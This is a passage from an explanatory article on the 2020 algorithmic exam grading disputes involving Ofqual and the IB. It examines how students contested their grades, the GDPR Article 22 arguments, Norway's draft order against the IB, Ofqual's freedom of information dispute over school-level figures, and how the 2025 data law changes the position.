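The IB's remedy was fairer between schools because its examiners had marked coursework to a common standard, so a 6 meant roughly the same everywhere. A CAG of A depended partly on how generous the school had been. Under Ofqual's formula, a cautious school with large classes had lost nothing by proposing modest grades, because the formula did not use them. After the reversal those grades counted, and the school could not raise them. A reader complained beneath Kolkman's article that some schools had followed the guidelines and their students were now suffering for it.

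The effect on poorer students is harder to judge. Halfon quoted Department for Education figures for grades C and above, in which the gap between CAGs and calculated grades was 10.42 per cent for students from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34 per cent for those from higher ones. On that measure, poorer students had lost more under the formula and regained more when it was dropped. Taylor answered that standardisation had given strong candidates from disadvantaged communities a better relative outcome than CAGs did, and had reduced the advantage of private schools. Both may be right, because the pattern across all grades from C upwards can differ from the pattern among the top grades.

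Higher grades also put pressure on university places. The government had capped each university's growth that year at 5 per cent, according to Kolkman, with financial penalties for going over, but it dropped the cap when it switched to CAGs. Even so, many students who had missed an offer on Thursday and met it on Monday might have found their course already full. Taylor acknowledged to MPs that the affair had also disrupted universities and the following year's candidates. IB students had waited six weeks for their new grades, and although the IB told universities about the changes, it had no power to restore lost places.

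### Why these students could contest their grades

Simonite's second article, "Skewed Grading Algorithms Fuel Backlash Beyond the Classroom", was his August report for WIRED on the wider backlash. This section does not describe its contents because the text was not available and no independent summary was found. Other writers at the time asked why students had overturned their scores when people scored by algorithms elsewhere rarely do.

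Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who had attacked the IB's secrecy in July, gave one answer in a Bloomberg column. The Macau Daily Times reprinted it on 10 September as *Mutant algorithms are coming for your education* (2020), two days after she announced it on her blog, mathbabe, in *Three Updates* (2020). The column's title came from Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who had blamed a "mutant" algorithm for the A-level results. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) records that he had earlier called the same results "robust" and "dependable".

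O'Neil argued that nearly all algorithms are mutants and that people rarely notice. Someone scored by a computer for a mortgage, an insurance policy or a job often never sees the score, has nothing to compare it with and cannot find others with the same complaint. Tens of thousands of students, by contrast, got their grades at once, knew what their teachers had expected and could compare results with classmates. Their angry parents could also put pressure on politicians.

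Prospect's *The A-level disaster is an unnerving sign of things to come* asked why the public was not equally outraged by software that filters out job applicants before the interview. One possible answer, following O'Neil's argument, is that a rejected applicant doesn't know who else applied or how the others scored, and has often had no earlier assessment that would make the rejection look odd.

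Kolkman also argued that data scientists put great effort into checking and explaining their models, but that this work has little effect without a "critical audience" of outsiders who examine the system and press for changes. Developers, he wrote, are too close to their own work to do this themselves.

The A-level case supports him, with a qualification. Ofqual received some 12,000 replies to its spring consultation on its plans, and MPs pointed out problems in July, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Big Tech* (2020). So the plan had critics before the results came out, but its exact formula was still unpublished. The government gave way only when students had grades to show.

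The IB's students are a harder test for both arguments. They were spread over 146 countries, with an average of 56 candidates per school, and had no single ministry to protest outside. They could still make the comparisons that O'Neil describes, since a student whose final grade is below both the coursework grade and the prediction can see that something is wrong without knowing the formula. Organising was harder, but they had a petition and some press coverage, and principals in Britain, Hong Kong, India, Finland and Norway protested on their behalf, according to Human Rights Watch's *Algorithm Shouldn’t Decide Students’ Future* (2020). The most useful pressure probably came from the 700 schools that asked for reviews. A school can see the results of a whole class, whereas loan applicants have no equivalent body to collect their cases, and the IB said that the schools' evidence had led to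 the new rule.

Attention was still uneven. Under Kolkman's article, one reader complained that IB students had been the first to suffer and that everyone had forgotten them. Kolkman replied that he would like to learn more and asked for something to read. The IB students waited six weeks for a correction, while the English students waited four days, and the IB correction left some students out. This fits the view that a weaker audience gets a slower and weaker remedy, but it is only one comparison, and the two exam bodies also differed in what they could offer instead.

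That last difference is important in Pi and colleagues' study of 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems. The A-level dispute was among those settled within a year. In these cases, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an easy alternative. Publicity and organised opposition alone were often not enough. For instance, protests by Google's employees against a cloud contract with the Israeli government failed because the contract did not allow the company to withdraw. The researchers chose disputes that had left a public record, so their study cannot show how often people fail to start one.

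Both exam bodies already had other grades they could use. Ofqual could replace the formula's grades in a few days because schools had submitted CAGs in June, and the IB had its coursework grades. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual's grades must by law command public confidence, so public anger was itself evidence that the regulator was failing at its job. Most companies have no such duty, so a lender can keep using the same score even if the people it turns down lose confidence in it.

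## Data protection and freedom of information disputes over the grades

Some students and parents turned to the law. Data protection law restricts what an organisation may do with personal information, including grades, so it gave students a possible way to challenge their own results. Freedom of information law lets anyone ask a public body for records it holds, so students and parents could use it to find out how the model had affected other students' results.

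### Whether a computer had made the decision

In August 2020 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applied in the UK. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, pointed out that the right dated from 1995 and that hardly anyone had used it. The association thought that, on the face of it, lawmakers had created the right for exactly this kind of case.

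Losing a university place is clearly a significant effect, so the dispute was over whether the grading decisions were "solely" automated. *Potential data protection challenges to A-level results* (2020), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives Ofqual's position as reported the day after the results by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates both data protection and freedom of information in the UK. Ofqual had told the ICO that applying the model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers took part in decisions on grades. But the firm noted that Ofqual's own privacy impact assessment described "automated elements as well as human elements". That wording would support a claim that the decisions were not solely automated, but not Ofqual's broader claim that there was no automated decision-making at all.

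Teachers played a real part in the grading because their ranking of students determined who got which of the available grades. Few automated systems start from such a careful human judgement of the person being assessed.

In *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, Cyndecka, a law professor at the University of Bergen, argued in relation to the IB that people can supply the inputs without making the decision. Cyndecka considered the automated processing to be the calculation that turns those inputs into a result. A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if someone reviews that result and weighs other factors before making it final. A teacher's prediction doesn't count as such a review because it goes into the formula before there is a result.

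On this test, Ofqual's position looks weak for large classes. A teacher who ranked a student third did not know whether third place would bring an A* or an A. The formula determined the grade without using the one the teacher had proposed. In a class of three, however, students received their CAGs, so their school had in effect decided their grades. Two students taking the same subject in the same summer could therefore have had different rights under Article 22 because one was in a bigger class.

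A ruling in the students' favour might not have invalidated the model, because Ofqual was carrying out a minister's direction and could have argued that the law authorised automated grading. In that case, the Data Protection Act 2018 let a student ask for the decision to be reconsidered, or for a new one that was not solely automated. IAPP thought the request would probably have to go to the exam board that awarded the grade, although Ofqual had designed the model. Students could still have made this request themselves, whereas only a school or college could use the official appeals system.

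It is less clear what a human reviewer would have looked at. The exam boards had no student work, so they would have had to rely on the CAG or ask for more evidence. They might also have had too little time. If 39 per cent of 718,000 grades were below the CAG, requests to review one in ten of those 280,000 or so grades would have meant about 28,000 reviews in the few weeks before term.

Ofqual dropped the calculated grades on 17 August, before any court had ruled on the dispute. The ICO had told students to raise their concerns with the exam boards before coming to it. Mishcon de Reya found this odd, since the GDPR requires the regulator to handle complaints and doesn't require people to complain elsewhere first.

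### Norway's draft order against the IB

In July the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research wrote to the IB after receiving several letters from distressed graduates and parents, and asked how that year's grading differed from normal. The ministry's power to act was limited because Norwegian schools teach the IB diploma outside the national system. The country's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, had a stronger legal basis because the GDPR also applies in Norway. In early August it sent the IB a draft order to redo the grades.

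The order rested on three principles of the GDPR. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, describe how the authority applied them:

- **Fairness.** Students could not reasonably have expected the IB to adjust their grades according to how other students at their school had done. This was the authority's objection to school context.
- **Transparency.** The IB had not explained its formula well enough, given how much the grades mattered. Any new model would have to come with an account of how each factor counted.
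- **Accuracy.** A grade is supposed to show a student's own academic level. The authority considered that the IB's grades were predictions of exam results, and that nobody could predict those accurately.

Cyndecka supports the third ground with the *Nowak* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the accuracy principle covers the assessment of academic work. But this ground is too broad. A CAG also predicts an exam result, so the same reasoning would rule out the grades that England adopted a few days later, and probably any grade awarded without an exam or other assessed work. Fairness is the stronger objection because it targets the one input that came from other students.

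The earlier candidates also had rights. Cyndecka pointed out that the IB had processed their personal data to calculate school context and needed a legal basis for doing so. The IB could not have fully answered this by saying it had anonymised the old results, because anonymising personal data is itself processing. Breaches of the GDPR's basic principles can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

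The draft order could also have affected grades well beyond Norway. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on a data protection adviser's personal blog, Information Rights and Wrongs, argued that the IB could hardly redo only the Norwegian students' grades, because it had used the same method on everyone. If it did, regulators across Europe would presumably have to investigate.

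The post added that the IB had submitted its model to Ofqual before using it. According to O'Hare and Amparbeng, the IB cited Ofqual's approval in its defence. The blogger wondered whether this made Ofqual a "controller" of the IB's data, legally responsible for it alongside the IB. That seems unlikely, because a controller decides why and how to process the data, and a regulator that reviews another body's plan does not normally decide either.

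### The IB's reply and the question of jurisdiction

The IB had until 21 August to answer. On 17 August it announced its revised grades, and the blogger thought the Norwegian investigation might have been one reason. The revision only partly met the authority's objections. It removed school context from the results of students who moved to their coursework grade, but not from the results of those who kept their original grade.

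Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), relying on a Norwegian news site, reports that the IB's lawyers denied any breach of the GDPR. They also said that Norway was the wrong country to conduct an investigation, because the relevant operations were in the UK.

The second point depends on how the GDPR divides cases between countries. If an organisation has no base in the GDPR system but serves people there, the regulator in each country where it serves people can act against it. If it has a base in the system, the regulator in the country of its main establishment there takes the lead. Datatilsynet had treated the IB as a Swiss organisation, and Switzerland is not in the system. The IB's lawyers pointed to its office in Cardiff, which would have made the ICO the lead regulator because the UK remained in the system until the end of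 2020.

This was more than a delaying tactic, since the IB did manage its assessment from the UK, as O'Hare and Amparbeng mention. But for the students it meant swapping a regulator that had already drafted an order for one that had not announced a view. In early September the ICO told Tes only that it was "engaging with both the IBO and our Norwegian colleagues".

Tes' *Legal challenge possible over IB results* (2020) reports that a parents' group had approached the law firm Mishcon de Reya about a possible case and counted about 50 people with a strong interest in joining it. The group's founder, Chris Stutz, called the IB "almost fully unresponsive" and said that many universities were not holding places for students who were appealing. EU students who deferred for a year would also lose their right to pay the lower British home fees after Brexit.

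Searches found no final decision in the Norwegian case. Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2020*, lists 13 decisions that year to impose fines or penalty payments. They concerned camera surveillance, information security, monitoring at work and credit checks, so the IB was not fined in 2020. The authority could still have issued an order without a fine, acted later or passed the case to the ICO.

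### What the exam bodies disclosed

Critics of both exam bodies complained of secrecy, but the bodies had withheld different things. An organisation can withhold its method, which includes the inputs and the steps of the calculation. It can describe the method but withhold the weights, which determine how much each input counts. Or it can publish both but not disclose whose grades changed and by how much.

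| | IB | Ofqual |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Outlined before the results | Published in detail on A-level results day |
| Weights | Withheld | Published on A-level results day |
| Effects | Overall averages and pass rates | National totals and an analysis by student background, but no figures for each school |

Cyndecka wrote that neither the IB nor Ofqual had properly explained how it awarded the grades. The criticism is right about the IB but too harsh on Ofqual, whose technical report set out the formula.

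A statistician can judge from the method whether the approach makes sense, but a student also needs the weights to check a grade. To find out whether students in poor areas lost more than others, outsiders need to see the effects on grades, because these depend not only on the method and weights but also on what teachers proposed and how schools had done before.

### The request for each school's figures

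On 15 August 2020, two days after the A-level results, someone asked Ofqual what percentage of students at each A-level provider in England had had their teacher-assessed grades moved up or down, and by how many grades. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2021) records the exchange.

Ofqual first referred the requester to the national totals in its technical report. When the requester explained that they wanted a list of schools, Ofqual refused, saying the figures were personal information. The requester replied that they had asked for no personal data, only a school's name and a few percentages. In November Ofqual accepted that its reason had been wrong and instead cited section 36(2)(c) of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information whose release would be likely to prejudice "the effective conduct of public affairs".

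Ofqual's main reason for withholding the adjustments was that the government had promised in March 2020 not to publish school-level results for that year, so that teachers could make difficult judgements without fear of criticism. Ofqual argued that publishing the adjustments would damage teachers' trust. This was a current concern when the ICO considered the case, because ministers had also cancelled the 2021 exams and teachers were again deciding grades. Ofqual also expected people to compare schools and label some lenient or unreliable, which would leave schools with extreme figures spending time dealing with bad publicity.

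The ICO ordered disclosure on 5 August 2021 and gave Ofqual 35 days to comply. It agreed that release would be likely to cause some prejudice, so the exemption applied, but this exemption gives way if the public interest in disclosure is greater. On most of the particular harms it disagreed with Ofqual:

- The Department for Education had made the promise, and Ofqual had not.
- Schools had a legal obligation to deal with their regulator, whether or not they trusted it.
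- The figures named no teachers or departments, and the prospect of scrutiny might make teachers more careful.
- The students of 2020 had already moved on to university or work, so doubts about the withdrawn grades would do them little further harm.

The factors the ICO cited in favour of disclosure were the number of students the model had marked down, claims that the model broke Article 22 and discrimination law, and the requester's concern about low-performing schools in deprived areas. The ICO said that many large adjustments at a school raised valid questions about how the school had arrived at its grades.

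Ofqual's argument was stronger here than the ICO acknowledged. Suppose the model lowered 60 per cent of grades at one school and 20 per cent at another. The first school may have been generous, or it may have had an unusually good year that the formula did not account for, while the second may have had small classes that kept their CAGs. A newspaper table would not show which explanation was right, and readers would probably assume that the first school had been generous. But this is a reason to publish the figures with an explanation, and perhaps with class sizes. Researchers could have matched the figures to data on each school's intake to test the requester's suspicion, which they cannot do with national totals.

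*Ofqual* (2021), the ICO's summary of the case, lists Ofqual's appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. The dispute then reached the Upper Tribunal, where Judge Jacobs found in October 2023 that the First-tier Tribunal had not given adequate reasons for the weight it put on the public interest in disclosure, so the case had to be heard again (*Ofqual v Information Commissioner*, 2023).

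That was a win for Ofqual, but the judge's two directions for the rehearing were less helpful to it. First, a public authority could not rely on information that was going to become public soon after it refused a request. Second, the tribunal did not have to take a "precautionary approach" to evidence from a body with knowledge and expertise that the tribunal lacked, and should assess Ofqual's predictions of harm as it would any other evidence.

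A search did not find the result of the rehearing, so it is unclear whether Ofqual ever had to release the figures. The request was more than three years old by the time of the 2023 ruling. IB students could not use the Act to request information from the IB, because the Act covers public authorities and the IB is a private foundation.

### The official review of the models

In March 2021, the Office for Statistics Regulation published the review that the Royal Statistical Society had asked for, covering the grading models of all four UK nations. The review found that the regulators had acted with integrity and that a model-based approach would always have struggled to win public confidence, which is close to what Taylor, Ofqual's chair, had told MPs. But it also linked confidence to things the regulators could influence, including how openly they explained the models' limitations and how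 they used outside technical scrutiny.

The review came too late to change anyone's grade. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has a much wider remit, did not hold its hearings on children and young people until autumn 2025.

### Would the scheme be lawful now?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22 allowed significant decisions to be solely automated only if one of the three exceptions applied. The new articles generally permit such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

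The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. This makes Ofqual's 2020 argument harder to sustain, at least for large classes, because the teachers' work came before the decision and the model then predicted performance from data about the school and its students. However, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could try to settle the question in a regulator's favour.

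Losing that argument would matter less than before, because a similar scheme would probably be lawful under the new articles if it came with the required safeguards. Ofqual's formula used GCSE results, schools' past grades and rank orders, none of which is normally sensitive data in the legal sense. Students would have to be told about the decision and be able to put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The 2020 appeals would not have been enough, because students could not bring them. The scheme would also have to satisfy equality law and the GDPR's general principles of fairness, transparency and accuracy, on which Norway based its draft order.

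The original Article 22 still applies to IB students in Norway and the EU. The UK has left the system of lead regulators, so the IB could no longer use its Cardiff office to send a complaint from Oslo to the ICO. It might name its office in the Netherlands instead.

Human intervention would be the hardest safeguard to provide. Ofqual would have to collect students' work before results came out, or arrange for schools to supply it quickly afterwards, and find enough examiners to read it before university places filled up.
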